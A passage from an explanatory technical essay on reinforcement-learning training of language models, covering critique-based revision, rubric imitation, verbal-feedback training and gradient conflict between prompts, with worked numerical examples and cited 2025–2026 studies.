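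In one of the two methods, the policy answers a prompt, reads a critique and revises its answer. Training then raises the probability of giving the revised answer from the prompt alone, in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If the first attempts average 0.25 and every revision earns 1, each revision has an advantage of 0.75. Subtracting the revisions' own average instead would make every advantage zero, even though the critiques had helped raise the average reward from 0.25 to 1.

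This method still applies one number to every token of the revised answer, but it helps with credit assignment because the revision can keep the diagnosis and replace the cruel last sentence. A positive update then no longer reinforces the cruelty. The other method trains the policy to predict the critique. Both methods beat standard GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition maths and creative writing. Because both use scalar rewards as well as critiques, these results are evidence that critiques are a good supplement to scalar rewards, but not that they can replace them.

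A more direct approach trains the policy, without showing it the rubric, to match the predictions it makes when it can see the rubric. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 55.3 to 50.4. Combining it with the usual rubric rewards gave an average of 56.7, below the 60.3 from those rewards alone.

They also prove that imitation can lower the reward even when the rubric improves the policy's answers. Here is an example with three possible phrases:

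| Phrase | Reward | Probability without the rubric | Probability with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| Decent | 0.6 | 50% | 5% |
| Poor | 0 | 49% | 45% |

The average reward is 0.31 without the rubric and 0.53 with it. Yet a small step towards the probabilities with the rubric, of the kind the proof assumes, lowers the average. The excellent phrase starts out so rare that even a large proportional increase adds little, and about nine tenths of the probability that the decent phrase loses goes to the poor one. A policy that fully matched the probabilities with the rubric would earn a higher average reward, so the proof shows that the reward can fall during training, but not that it must be lower at the end.

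*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) goes furthest. It trains a policy to produce responses that fit a given piece of feedback, with no scalar reward. A developer could then ask for a response that people would call "accurate and kind". But someone still has to decide which feedback to aim for. "Thorough and technical" would be right for the doctor but wrong for the frightened patient, so the mapping from context to standard is still necessary.

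### Opposed updates from different prompts

Even if training gave every token the right credit, the updates for different prompts could conflict, because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) say in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* that two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. A small step along one gradient then makes the other's objective worse.

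A policy with two weights shows how this happens. Let the log-odds of the technical answer over the plain one be $\theta_1+\theta_2$ when a doctor asks and $\theta_1$ when a patient asks. Both weights start at zero, and each person gains 1 point from the right answer. Leaving out a common factor of one quarter, the gradients are

$$g_{\text{doctor}}=(1,\,1),\qquad g_{\text{patient}}=(-1,\,0),\qquad g_{\text{doctor}}\cdot g_{\text{patient}}=-1$$

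The two updates sum to $(0,1)$. They cancel on the shared weight $\theta_1$, so the first step improves the doctor's answers and leaves the patient's unchanged. As the doctor's answers improve, the doctor's gradient shrinks and the patient's gradient starts to lower $\theta_1$. Eventually, both get answers that suit them. But if the doctor's reward gap were twice as large, the first sum would be $(1,2)$, and the patient's answers would initially become more technical.

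The reward model ranks both pairs of answers correctly throughout this example. The policy still has to learn which standard applies in each context, by giving $\theta_2$ a large enough role. With only $\theta_1$, it could never suit both people, however good the reward model was.

Gradient surgery removes the part of each gradient that points against the other:

$$g_i' = g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j \quad\text{when } g_i\cdot g_j<0$$

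In the example, the doctor's gradient becomes $(0,1)$, the patient's becomes $(-0.5,0.5)$, and the sum is $(-0.5,1.5)$. The doctor's log-odds still rise by 1, but the patient's now fall by 0.5, so the first step improves both sets of answers.

Cai and colleagues found frequent conflicts between maths and general chat when they trained on both together. Changing the proportions didn't solve this, since a Qwen model trained with nine maths prompts for every chat prompt still did worse at maths than one trained on maths alone. Applying gradient surgery separately to each part of the network raised the average over all their benchmarks from 40.4 to 44.9 for Qwen, and from 25.9 to 30.2 for a Llama model. Surgery on the whole network's gradient did almost as well, at 44.2 for Qwen and 30.1 for Llama.

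But measuring conflict over the whole network can miss damage. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its maths score fell from 66.5 after the maths stage to 57.7 at the end. Yet when they trained on all four tasks together, the gradients for maths and question answering were nearly at right angles over the whole network but conflicted in some parts of it.

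One explanation is that the inner product predicts only the effect of a very small step. If later training moves the weights by $\delta$, the change in the maths loss is approximately

$$g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the maths loss and the matrix $H$ describes its curvature. The first term can be close to zero while the second is large, if the weights move in a direction to which maths is sensitive. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) studies a related problem, interference between consecutive updates, which methods that compare gradients within a single step do not directly address.

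These experiments are only indirect evidence about doctors and patients. Maths and chat prompts look quite different and require different skills, whereas two biopsy questions may differ by one phrase and require opposite rankings of the same answers. The biopsy questions could be harder to separate because the policy processes them in much the same way.

Defenders can reply that larger models have more room to keep contexts apart. In the two-weight example, giving doctors and patients separate weights would make the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, which don't conflict. Ding and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that training on different tasks mostly changed different neurons, and that a short return to maths restored the maths score to 66.0 with little effect on the other tasks, so even their small model had room for all four. But they tested only one size of model, and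 Cai and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from different families, so neither study can show whether conflict shrinks as models grow.
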